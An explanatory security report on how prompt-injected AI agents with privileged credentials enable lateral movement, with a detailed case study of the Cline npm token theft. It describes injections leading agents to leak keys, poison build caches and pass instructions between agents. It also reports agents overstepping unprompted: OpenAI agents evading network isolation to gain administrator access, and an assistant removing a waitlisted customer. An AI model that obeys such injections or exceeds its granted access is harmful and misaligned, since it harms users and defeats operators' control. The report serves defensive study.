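# Lateral movement through AI agents with privileged access

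## What is lateral movement, and what does an AI agent's access add to it?

Lateral movement is the use of access to one computer system to gain access to others. An intruder who breaks into an office laptop usually wants something on another system, such as a payroll database or build server, and has to reach it from the laptop. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes intruders exploring a network to find their target and then moving through several systems and accounts to reach it.

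An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on other systems. Its operator gives it credentials, which are the keys, tokens, passwords or roles that let it do so. Companies connect agents to email, code repositories, cloud accounts and servers, often several at once. Someone who can get an agent to read their text may therefore be able to influence what happens on systems they can't log in to.

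### Network connections and stolen credentials

Before AI agents, lateral movement took two main forms. In one, the attacker uses a compromised machine to reach a service on another machine over the network, exploits a programming error in that service, and runs their own code there. Defenders respond by patching the service and dividing the network so that fewer machines can reach each other.

In the other form, the attacker logs in and needs no programming error. They take a password, key or open session from the first machine and use it on the next, which accepts them as the account's owner. MITRE's catalogue covers remote log-ins to servers, log-ins to cloud services, and the use of stolen application tokens to bypass the usual log-in step. According to MITRE, an intruder who uses legitimate credentials and the tools already on the system may be harder to spot than one who installs remote-access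 software.

### What an agent holds

The US standards institute NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips the model with tools. The software gives the model a list of available tools. The model writes a structured request that names one of them and fills in the details. The software then carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single tool protocol.

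They also point out that the user who asks for a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The service receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but no information about who wanted the action. The harm a bad request can do therefore depends heavily on what the credential permits.

An SSH key lets its holder log in to a particular account on a server over an encrypted connection and run any command that account can run. If the account is an administrator's, the holder controls the whole machine. Keys stored on that machine may give the holder access to other machines.

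A cloud role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on within an account at a cloud provider. Depending on the permissions, the holder can read stored files, start or delete machines, fetch other secrets, or grant permissions to someone else.

A repository token lets a program act on a code-hosting service without a person logging in. A read-only token exposes source code. A token with write permission lets the holder change the code, and if an automated system builds and ships that code, the change can reach everyone who installs the software.

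OAuth is a protocol that lets a user give one application access to their account at another service. The service gives the application a token limited to the permissions the user approved. Whoever holds the token can, for example, read the user's mail or calendar without knowing the password, until the token expires or the user revokes it.

Many of these credentials provide standing access, which stays valid whether or not a task needs it. Together, the credentials determine the agent's blast radius, which is everything someone could read or change by misusing the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives two examples of access broader than the job requires: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Two ways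 to shrink the blast radius are least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its work requires, and just-in-time access, which grants permission when a task needs it and withdraws it soon after.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. The programmer and writer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In that attack, a website visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them.

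*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by the attacker's relation to the victim. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, which emerged in 2023, the victim is a user whose agent retrieves text that the attacker planted in a web page, document or email. One planted page can affect every user whose agent reads it, and the attacker needs no account on any system the agent uses. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

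In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a recruitment tool that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies.

Database engineers solved the older problem with parameterised queries, which mark the visitor's input as a value that the engine never executes, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model uses the whole sequence to predict what comes next. Developers can label each part and train the model to respect the labels, but the labels are only a learned cue. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*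 (2026), when a passage's label conflicts with its style, the style dominates the model's internal representation of who is speaking.

Researchers had already named the gap and tried to measure it: *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* introduced a formal measure of separation, on the ground that no accepted definition existed. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, went further and proved a limit. Suppose an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess its provenance, that is, which source it came from. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

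½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when those distributions never overlap. The observer can be right every time only if there is no overlap at all. At the level of single tokens some overlap is certain, since trusted and untrusted authors use the same words and the model maps each word to the same vector. For the richer states that a model builds from context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, so there the conclusion is only as strong as the assumption. They add a separate argument, that no finite amount of training can certify the same response to the endless ways of encoding the same content.

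The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a particular model's attack success rate (the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) still has to be measured by experiment. The theorem also does not apply to controls outside the model, such as an authorization gateway, which allows or refuses each tool call.

Even if a system could perfectly separate instructions from data, some legitimate tasks would still require an agent to act on instructions found in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the examples of agents that learn how to use a service from its documentation or follow links they find on a page. An agent that refused all such instructions would lose utility, the share of legitimate test tasks that it completes.

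### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems architect Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a special licence, under which the operating system let it write to files in SYSX.

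SYSX also held a file called BILL, which contained the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

Hardy found it hard to say what should have stopped this. The compiler could have rejected file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting SYSX in particular would have required foresight, because the directory's name did not exist when programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and a user with proper access might want output there anyway. A list of forbidden names would have needed an update for every new sensitive file, since BILL was not the only one. The code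 that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its licence for an unrelated and sensible purpose.

He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the licence. Its programmers meant it to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply. This makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The trick depends on ambient authority, which a program can use just by naming a target, because of the identity it runs under. The user supplied a name that carried no permission, and the compiler's licence automatically provided the permission.

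Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also required permission. Hardy preferred to solve the problem with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name one resource and what the holder may do with it.

### The agent as deputy

An AI agent can be in the same position as the compiler. It acts under its own credentials, but the text it reads can name the target. If a customer's message leads a support agent to open another customer's records, the database checks only the agent's permission and allows the access, even though the customer who sent the message doesn't have permission to see those records.

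*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack using R, the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. The attack occurs when (user, target) is not in R, (agent, target) is in R, and the agent reaches the target on the user's behalf. In the paper's example, an employee asks to see everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access to the personnel database for administrative work. This definition concerns a logged-in user, but with indirect injection the beneficiary may be a stranger. Surapani and colleagues therefore describe indirect injection as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human who set the task. They note that an inbox is both a system the agent has permission to read and a channel through which outsiders can send it messages.

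The agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler was. In Hardy's example, the user controlled only a file name, and the compiler's code fixed everything else. Injected text can influence which tool the agent calls, which target it acts on, and what it does next. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". In his view, engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can use the agent's tools directly.

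Hardy's compiler did its damage within one machine's file system. An agent with credentials for several systems can carry the same mistake from one to another, which makes the confused deputy a means of lateral movement. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, uses the term "trust bridge" for the arrangement in which one agent uses both a privileged system and a place where outsiders can write, and nothing else connects the two.

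Schneider, a security consultant, presents this as a third class of lateral movement. He argues that it differs from ordinary credential abuse, even though the agent uses credentials on the attacker's behalf, because the attacker never acquires them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also lists the manipulation of an authorized agent separately from the theft and reuse of its token. Whether this deserves its own class is partly a matter of taste, but the distinction matters in practice because replacing a stolen credential locks out the thief but doesn't stop an attacker from manipulating an agent that rightfully receives the new one. An attacker can also combine the two methods by manipulating an agent into disclosing a token and then using the token directly.

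An agent's access can also make lateral movement harder to detect. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do.

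### Agents that exceed their task unprompted

All of these attacks need an outsider, but an agent can also overstep with nobody manipulating it. NIST treats this as a separate risk, in which an uncompromised model still threatens a system. One example is specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of a goal in a way its author did not want. The Australian guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a real but minor case reported by ABC News. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

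*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a far more serious case from July 2026, during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation of agents with some model-level safeguards disabled. The agents used a shared software-package service to communicate between supposedly isolated runs and get around network restrictions. They compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. This was clearly lateral movement, although no external attacker directed it. A limit on what an agent can reach applies even in cases like this, where filtering incoming text for malicious instructions doesn't help because nobody has sent any.

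## How does one injected instruction reach a second system?

An injected instruction enters through one agent when that agent reads it. To do damage elsewhere, it needs some connection between that agent and another system. Often the connection is a permission that the agent's operator granted on purpose. In other cases the connection is unplanned, such as when the agent edits a file that another program trusts or finds a key that someone left on the machine where the agent runs.

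### Blast radius as a graph

A directed graph is a convenient way to describe these connections. Each node is an identity, such as a user account, a cloud role or an agent, or a system, such as a server or a database. An arrow from one node to another means that control of the first gives access to the second. The agent's blast radius is every node that someone can reach from the agent by following arrows. If a is the agent and V is the set of nodes, then

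B(a) = {v ∈ V : a path of arrows leads from a to v}

A path can have any number of steps, but a list of permissions usually covers only one. The relation R in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, for example, records whether the agent may access a target, but not where that access leads. *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (The Hacker News, 2026), which draws on research by the security vendor Token Security, likewise says that permissions describe direct access and don't reveal every route an agent could put together.

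Suppose a company gives a coding agent a token that can change one repository and a cloud role that can read log files. A build server automatically runs the repository's code. The server holds a token for publishing packages and a cloud role for updating the live service, which can read the customer database. The agent has direct access to two systems, but its blast radius contains six: the repository, the logs, the build server, the package registry, the live service and the database. If the company makes the repository token read-only, the agent can no longer influence the build, and the blast radius shrinks to the repository and the logs, assuming nobody left a password in the source code.

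As the example suggests, reading a system and changing it need separate nodes because each allows different next steps. The graph describes the worst case, showing where an attack could go without estimating how likely each step is. It understates the danger if an arrow is missing.

Anyone who can write text that an agent reads has a path into the agent, and this path is easy to miss. If a stranger can post a comment that the agent will process, the stranger can potentially reach everything the agent can affect.

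### One agent with tools on both systems

The most direct route is a single agent that reads from one system and acts on another, an arrangement Schneider calls a trust bridge. In IdentityMesh, an August 2025 case catalogued by Brodt and colleagues, text in a GitHub issue led Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to disclose a user's Gmail messages. The issue's author needed no access to the mailbox because Comet already had it. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reported a similar weakness involving Microsoft's service for hosting and building code. Hidden text there could get a coding agent to read sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

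The agent may have permission to make every tool call in such an attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes that individually permitted operations can add up to a sequence that nobody authorised. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of an agent that reads a database and sends the contents out over chat. A company may have a good reason to allow each of these actions on its own.

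Permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and the missing control is a check on the combination. An authorization gateway could block outgoing messages once the agent has read confidential records, or the company could give the two tools to separate agents. Schneider recommends that no agent session combine sensitive data, untrusted input and a way to communicate with the outside, which Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". This rule targets data theft. An agent that deletes servers does harm without sending anything out, so Schneider also advises against letting one agent connect untrusted input to any highly privileged action.

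### Shared files that a more privileged program trusts

An agent with no access to a privileged system can still affect it by changing something the system will read later. This might be source code, a software package, or a build cache, which stores files from one automated build to speed up the next. In the attack a researcher demonstrated against the coding assistant Cline, an agent that sorted public issues shared a build cache with a process that could publish software.

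The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated the same route through source code in August 2025. Text in a GitHub issue led GitHub's Copilot agent to add a backdoor to a software project, in a form that could pass human review. Anyone who built or installed the project afterward would have run the attacker's code. AgentHopper, another demonstration in the collection by Brodt and colleagues, spread from one coding agent to the next through the repositories they read and changed.

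The change may take effect long after it is made. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources and recorded separately where each attack entered and what triggered it. Of 34 attacks on agents' memories or document stores, 31 took effect only when an agent later retrieved the poisoned content. A test that ends with the agent's first response would miss these. The counts cover attacks that researchers have written about, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do.

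Here the privileged program treats everything in the shared store as coming from someone entitled to influence the program. Checking who last wrote to the store may not help, since the agent had permission to write there. The system lacks a boundary between writers with different privileges. For instance, a release process could keep its own cache or verify where each file came from before using it.

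Engineers may not think of the shared component as storage. One example is the package service that OpenAI's agents used to communicate in July 2026.

### Credentials near the agent

An agent runs on a machine, such as a developer's laptop or a company server, that often holds credentials meant for other programs. These credentials are stored in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to the programs it starts. If the agent can read files or run commands, those credentials are part of its blast radius, even though nobody meant to give it access to them.

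*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which text hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys from a settings file and leak them to an outsider. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. In AgentFlayer, another 2025 demonstration, a ticket in the project tracker Jira led the coding tool Cursor to disclose credentials. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reported that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust had reached an agent's cloud credentials through a package name.

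Running the agent in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine, helps only if the restrictions are configured correctly. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the autonomous agent OpenClaw, warns that misconfigured sandboxes often let restricted sessions use sensitive tools on the host machine.

The credentials can also leak without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, described a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead collected all the variables on the computer, leaking live passwords.

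It was never safe to assume that only the intended program would use a credential stored on a machine, though people tend to assume this. An agent adds to the risk because, unlike a conventional program, it may look for alternatives when a file is missing. The missing control is isolating the agent from secrets. A separate component can hold the credential and attach it to approved requests, so the agent never sees it.

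Once a secret gets out, the rest of the attack is ordinary lateral movement with a stolen credential.

### Messages to other agents

Some organisations have one agent read incoming material and another act on it, so the agent exposed to outsiders needs few permissions of its own. This division offers no protection if the second agent treats the first one's messages as orders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a government department's agent that asks for a refund because an attachment contained an instruction to do so. A second agent carries out the request because it came from the department's agent, which makes both agents confused deputies.

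*A2AS* (2025) describes a more destructive hypothetical case. One group of agents reads system logs and analyses failures, while another uses privileged access to repair the systems. An attacker plants an instruction in a log file, and the first group reads it and forwards it to the second. The result could be ransomware across the company. *A2AS* proposes controls that include giving the agents read-only access to the logs and a short list of permitted commands.

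In March 2024, researchers demonstrated a worm, Morris II, that spread between email assistants by getting each one to copy the malicious text into outgoing messages. That October, another demonstration, Prompt Infection, passed an instruction from agent to agent within one system. Of the 284 distinct attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues identified, 18 depended on this kind of spread. They warn that messages that look harmless individually may be harmful in combination, so a filter that inspects each message separately can miss the attack.

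In all of these cases, the receiving agent treats a message from a trusted agent as a request from someone entitled to make it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends authenticated messages as a defence against impersonation. Authentication shows which agent sent a message, but it doesn't help when an outsider has manipulated that agent. The systems lack a check on who made the original request and whether that person has permission for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that even when an agent verifies a permission, it may act on it several steps later, when the permission may no longer be valid, and that agent frameworks rarely check again.

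Most of these missing controls would contain an attack after the injection has succeeded. Researchers have given containment much less attention than prevention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 try to prevent an attack, 141 try to detect one, and only 48 try to contain the damage. The sources paired a safeguard with a particular attack 660 times but tested only 278 of those pairings, and the reviewers judged the protection strong in 32 of those tested.

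### Where repository, cloud and SSH access lead

An attacker who controls an agent with permission to change a repository can usually reach the build system, because build servers run repository code automatically. Those servers often hold credentials for publishing packages or updating live services, so the attacker can then reach customers' machines or the company's cloud account. Read-only access tends to expose fewer systems, unless the code contains secrets.

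A cloud role gives access to stored data and other identities. A role that can read a secrets store exposes every credential in it, and a role that can manage other roles may indirectly grant their permissions too. Some roles are valid in several accounts, so an attacker can move from a test account into a live one. These steps go through the cloud provider's management interface, so segmenting the company's internal network may not block them.

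SSH access to a server can expose other keys stored there, as well as the server's cloud role. Administrators sometimes install the same SSH key on many servers, in which case anyone who obtains that key can reach all of them.

There are few public cases of an injected agent moving between machines over SSH. Brodt and colleagues label none of the 36 cases they collected as this kind of movement. *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, by Hartman, describes a related incident from March 2026, in which attackers compromised LiteLLM, software that companies use to route requests to AI models, and harvested SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. However, they did this through the software supply chain, not by injecting instructions into an agent. The concern about agents with SSH keys therefore rests mainly on what such keys permit, with little direct evidence from incidents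 so far.

### Lateral movement in 36 published cases

The collection by Brodt and colleagues covers studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the injected text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the model does something that its training or instructions told it to refuse.
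3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt gets the model to reveal which tools and data are available.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives beyond one session, for example in the agent's memory.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or systems.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker achieves the goal, such as stealing data or money.

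Privilege escalation has an unusual meaning in this list because no account gains new permissions. An attack can skip stages. It may not need privilege escalation, the second stage, if the injected text asks for something the model would do anyway, but 33 of the 36 cases include it.

| Period | Cases | With lateral movement | With four or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
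| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 11 | 22 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. The number of cases with four or more stages is 21 in the abstract but 15 in the introduction, which matches the count for the last period alone. No case had more than five stages.

Lateral movement rose from a quarter of the cases in 2024 to 38% in the last period. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the sample is small, the researchers picked prominent cases, and many of those are demonstrations. Agents also gained more tools during these years, which gave researchers more connections to test.

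The definition of lateral movement is broad enough to include spread between applications on the same device and between users of the same email assistant. Four of the eleven cases count because the agent misused its own permissions. In one of them, the coding agent Devin exposed a service to the internet, which is serious but doesn't clearly involve access to a second system. But several cases that don't count ended with the attacker running code on the agent's machine, which might have allowed further movement.

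In five of the eleven cases, the attack spread without a persistence stage, so clearing the agent's memory between sessions would probably not have stopped it.

### Is this a new kind of lateral movement?

Orca Security, a cloud-security company, calls AI a third dimension of lateral movement, after network and identity. Schneider independently reached much the same view. Both sell services that address the problem, and Orca's evidence is a test with read-only cloud access and a hypothetical attack on business software.

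Schneider distinguishes this attack from ordinary credential abuse because the attacker never acquires the credential. That is true when the agent's own tools can reach both systems, but not when the agent leaks a key that the attacker then uses.

Schneider's answer, even where it holds, doesn't show that the attack is new. Hartman, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, describes a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud that two colleagues reported to Microsoft in February 2024. Customers gave the service extensive access to their cloud accounts so that it could look for security problems. Under certain conditions, it could disclose one customer's findings to unauthorised outsiders, a flaw Microsoft rated critical. The service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and neither case required a stolen credential or a language model.

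*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports the sceptics with a broader sample. It examines eleven attacks on real agents and finds that each violated decades-old security principles. All eleven let information flow where it should not have, and at least six involved excessive permissions. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) also treats the confused deputy as a classical problem that agents make worse because they control tools directly.

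Hartman points out that each of an agent's credentials may follow least privilege while all of them together give it a larger blast radius than any earlier service account had. The right limits are also harder to set for an agent because its needs change with every request, whereas a phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance.

On the graph, the arrows that leave an agent are ordinary permissions, which defenders already know how to restrict. The arrow into the agent is unusual because nobody grants it and it appears on no permission list. It exists for every customer, job applicant or stranger whose text the agent reads. Conventional software can have such an arrow when it contains a flaw like SQL injection, but a programmer can remove it by fixing the flaw. If David C is right that language models are inherently confusable, the arrow into an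 agent remains for as long as the agent reads outsiders' text. Agents would then have created a new and lasting way to start an old kind of lateral movement, which is a narrower claim than Schneider's or Orca's.

Government advice is consistent with this reading. The Australian government's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), tells organisations to align their use of agents with existing security frameworks. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the six agencies behind the guidance want agent security handled as part of general cybersecurity rather than as a separate discipline.

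Of existing practices, detection needs the most adjustment. Unusual network connections or failed log-ins trigger many alerts, but an agent that misuses its own permissions may cause neither. Schneider recommends logging where each input came from, which tool the agent called, whether a policy allowed the call, whether a human approved it, and what changed on other systems. David C adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack early.

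## How did a GitHub issue lead to an unauthorized software release?

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant whose makers had announced five million installs by early 2026. Developers can install it as a code editor extension from the Visual Studio Code Marketplace or OpenVSX, or as a command-line program from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized version of the command-line program. The thief probably obtained the token through an AI agent that Cline's makers used to sort bug reports.

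### From the first report to the release

Cline's maintainers added the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, to their public GitHub repository on 21 December 2025. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue there to report a bug or ask for a feature. Whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, started the agent on a temporary machine. The agent then read the issue and wrote a first response, which saved the maintainers work.

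The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could take control of this agent, and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), he followed up by emailing the company on 8 January and messaging its chief executive on 18 January, then emailed again on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials.

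The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. He forwarded the information to Cline. On 11 February the company told him that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. It had also checked every release from 21 December to 9 February, including 41 on npm, and found no unauthorized ones. It admitted that its response to his original report had been unacceptably slow.

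At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone published version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system at the security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorized one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. By then it had about 4,000 downloads.

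That number is close to Cline's usual download rate. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending on 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker didn't need to persuade anyone to install the program, because people and automated systems were already installing it.

### What the unauthorized version did

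Version 2.3.0 also installed OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, without asking the user. The program was otherwise identical to the previous release, according to Cline's security advisory (OSV, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, 2026). The editor extensions were unaffected. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026).

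Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the release was. Likhith described OpenClaw as a lasting foothold for an attacker, since it can run commands, read credentials and keep working in the background. Plate considered the impact low and compared the attack to a prank, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the release didn't start its background service. Plate's assessment fits this release better, since Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running.

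The advisory rates the incident as low severity, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, argues that it was as severe as such incidents get. Both judgments are defensible, depending on whether severity means the harm done or the harm the attacker could have done. The harm was small only because of what the attacker chose to install. With the same token, they could have published malware that collected credentials from developers' machines.

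### How the agent's job connected to the release job

Khan identified several design faults that together made it possible to reach the publishing tokens from a public issue. First, anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent, even with no rights in Cline's repository. The issue's title went directly into the agent's instructions. A public bug tracker has to accept text from strangers, so some risk of injection was hard to avoid, but Cline could decide what the agent could do after an injection.

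The agent could run commands, change files and fetch web pages, although sorting issues requires little more than reading them and posting replies. When Khan tested an injection on his own copy of the repository, the agent followed it every time. Because the agent could run commands, whoever controlled it also controlled the temporary machine. A conventional program could then carry out the rest of the attack, and the model would have no opportunity to refuse.

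The temporary machine was useful to an attacker mainly because Cline had not fully isolated it. The agent's job shared a build cache with the job that published nightly releases, which are test versions that Cline built automatically every night. On GitHub Actions, a job can read and write this cache even if its definition doesn't mention caching. The nightly job loaded software components from the cache while it had access to the publishing tokens, so anyone who could tamper with those components could run code where the tokens were available.

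Cline's production releases had better protection. Their release job didn't use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. But the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The two extension registries tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release.

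The approval rule applied to Cline's own release process, but npm accepted uploads from anyone with a valid token. An attacker with the nightly token could therefore bypass the rule by publishing directly to npm.

### Why the restricted repository token didn't help

GitHub gives each automated job a token for acting on the repository. Cline had limited the agent's token to reading the code and writing to issues, in line with the principle of least privilege. An attacker who controlled the agent therefore could not use that token to add a backdoor to the repository.

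The attack didn't require any change to the repository, though. The agent's job could write to the cache because of where it ran, regardless of its repository token's permissions. This let an agent for sorting issues influence releases, although nobody had decided that it should be able to. The job's cache access was a form of ambient authority, like the licence that let Hardy's compiler overwrite the billing file.

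Someone who reviewed only the job's listed permissions would have missed this. The list covered the code and the issues, and the only secret directly exposed to the job was the key that Cline used to pay for Claude. But an attack on the job could also reach the cache, the nightly release job, the publishing tokens for three registries, and the machine of every user who installed an update.

### The token that stayed active

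After Khan published his findings, Cline replaced its tokens for the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. On npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked their work on npm's token page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens. That page did not include the exposed token, so the token appeared to have been deleted.

The anonymous email gave Cline a second chance to find the mistake. But Cline's audit looked for unauthorized releases up to 9 February, which could show whether someone had already misused a token to publish, not whether a stolen token still worked. Cline could have checked that by trying to log in with the old token. On 17 February, Cline acknowledged to Khan that he had been right to warn it and that it should have investigated more carefully.

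Removing the agent stopped attackers from getting in through it, but did not invalidate the token that had already leaked. The thief could still use that token eight days later.

Cline revoked the correct token on the day of the release. It had already removed the agent and a similar automated reviewer of proposed code changes, and had stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache. It also promised to handle security reports faster and to set stricter limits on the privileges and secrets given to any future automation.

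The advisory adds that npm publishing now uses short-lived credentials issued through GitHub Actions. This may not have been entirely new, since Likhith found that Cline's earlier legitimate releases already used them. Plate points out that Cline had apparently left the older method enabled, against npm's recommendation, so the long-lived token still worked. Because version 2.3.0 was published with that token, it lacked the usual record of where it had been built, which was one of the signs that led both security companies to flag it.

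### Confirmed facts and inferences

Cline has confirmed the design faults and that an unauthorized person used a compromised npm token to publish version 2.3.0. How the attacker got the token is less certain. Cline describes the route through the agent as something an attacker could have used, and the AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited it. The Hacker News treats the release as the result of that route, but the evidence is circumstantial.

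The best evidence comes from Bargury, who used an AI tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue. An unknown account had opened the issue in Cline's repository on 28 January, and it contained an injection aimed at the agent. The text closely resembled tests that Khan had run in a separate copy of the repository. That copy was public at the time, and Bargury infers that the attacker found the tests there. Khan denies that the account was his.

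This account also fits the unusual failures that Khan noticed in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, soon after the issue appeared. Whoever stole the token probably did not learn of the route from Khan's public post. The nightly job ran once a day, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour of the post, so if the token leaked through the agent, it almost certainly did so earlier.

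The attacker more likely learned what to do from Khan's public test copy than from his post, which matters for judging his decision to publish the post. The unauthorized release came eight days after the post, but the injection attempt came 12 days before it, when Cline had already had Khan's private report for almost four weeks.

No published log shows the token leaving Cline's systems, and Bargury could not recover the program that the injected text pointed to. It is also uncertain who published the release. Bargury attributes with high confidence both the theft and the release to the same unknown account. A draft of his investigation, preserved in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), left open whether a different person had obtained the stolen tokens. That caution seems justified, because 20 days passed between the injection attempt and the release, and one person can easily pass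 a token to another.

Bargury also suspects that the attacker was a researcher seeking rewards for finding bugs. The account had tested a different attack on a repository belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier, and the unauthorized Cline release contained no malware. That motive is plausible, but the lack of malware doesn't establish what the attacker intended.

### Agents that copied private data into public repositories

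In the Cline case, the agent's repository token had narrow permissions and the danger came from the shared cache, but in a May 2025 demonstration the token itself gave too much access. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, which uses a common standard for connecting models to tools. The user had both public and private repositories and asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public one. An injection in one of the issues led the agent to read the private repositories and put what it found into a proposed code change that anyone could see. The leaked data included the test user's salary and plans to move abroad.

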